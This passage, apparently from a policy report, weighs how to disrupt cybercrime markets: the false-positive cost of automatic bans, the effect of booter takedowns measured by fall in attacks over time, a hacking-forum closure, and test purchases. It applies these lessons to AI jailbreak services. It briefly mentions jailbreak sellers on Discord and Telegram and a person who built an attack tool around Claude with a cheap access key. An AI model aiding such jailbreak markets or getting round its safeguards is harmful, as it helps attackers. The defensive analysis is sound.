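Automatic bans can also hit many lawful users, even when mistakes are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million users are criminals, and its software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one lawful user in 1,000 (these figures are invented). The software would ban 900 criminals and 999 innocent people. Human review and quick appeals would help. Developers could also give verified researchers looser limits, but that would make the researchers' accounts especially attractive to thieves.

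### Are frequent small takedowns better than one big one?

Multiplying the percentage fall in attacks by the number of weeks it lasted gives a rough score for comparing takedowns. Attacks fell by 21% for three weeks after the closure of Webstresser, a single large booter, which gives a score of 63. They fell by 32% for ten weeks after the FBI's broader operation in December 2018, which gives 320, or 192 if the effect lasted only six weeks. To match the FBI's operation, police would have needed between three and five closures like Webstresser's, assuming each worked as well as the last.

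Repeated takedowns probably would not all work equally well, because the second wave of booter seizures in 2023 had no clear effect on attacks. If each takedown cut attacks by 30% for six weeks, one a year would reduce the annual total by about 3.5%. Eight a year would reduce it by about 28% if they all worked equally well, but by only about 7% if each had half the effect of the one before.

The booter evidence therefore suggests that broad operations work better than a series of small ones. Repeated operations may still help, since Vu and colleagues found that customers' fears built up even when attack numbers recovered. Police have also varied their targets. In November 2024 they seized a review website that customers could use to find a reliable booter, and in December they seized 27 booters and identified 300 users for further action.

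Closing the places where sellers advertise may reduce cybercrime more than removing sellers one at a time. In October 2016 Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, shut its section for booters (DDoS-for-hire services). DDoS attacks were about 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks, although the timing could be a coincidence. The sellers then moved to Discord and Telegram, where many sellers of AI jailbreak services now advertise too. Another closure like that would be harder to arrange, and driving sellers into private groups would make them harder for police and researchers to watch.

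Repeated disruption works best when each round takes much more time or money from the seller than from the defender. McCoy and colleagues needed only a test purchase, usually for a few tens of dollars, to identify a bank account that a counterfeiter might take weeks to replace. They concluded that scattered complaints raise sellers' costs but only relentless follow-up makes them quit. AI developers can keep up the pressure more easily than police because they can close accounts every day. But Trim, who built an attack tool around Claude, paid only $4 for his access key. Closing keys like his will achieve little unless the developer also blocks the jailbreak and finds out where the dealer gets the keys.
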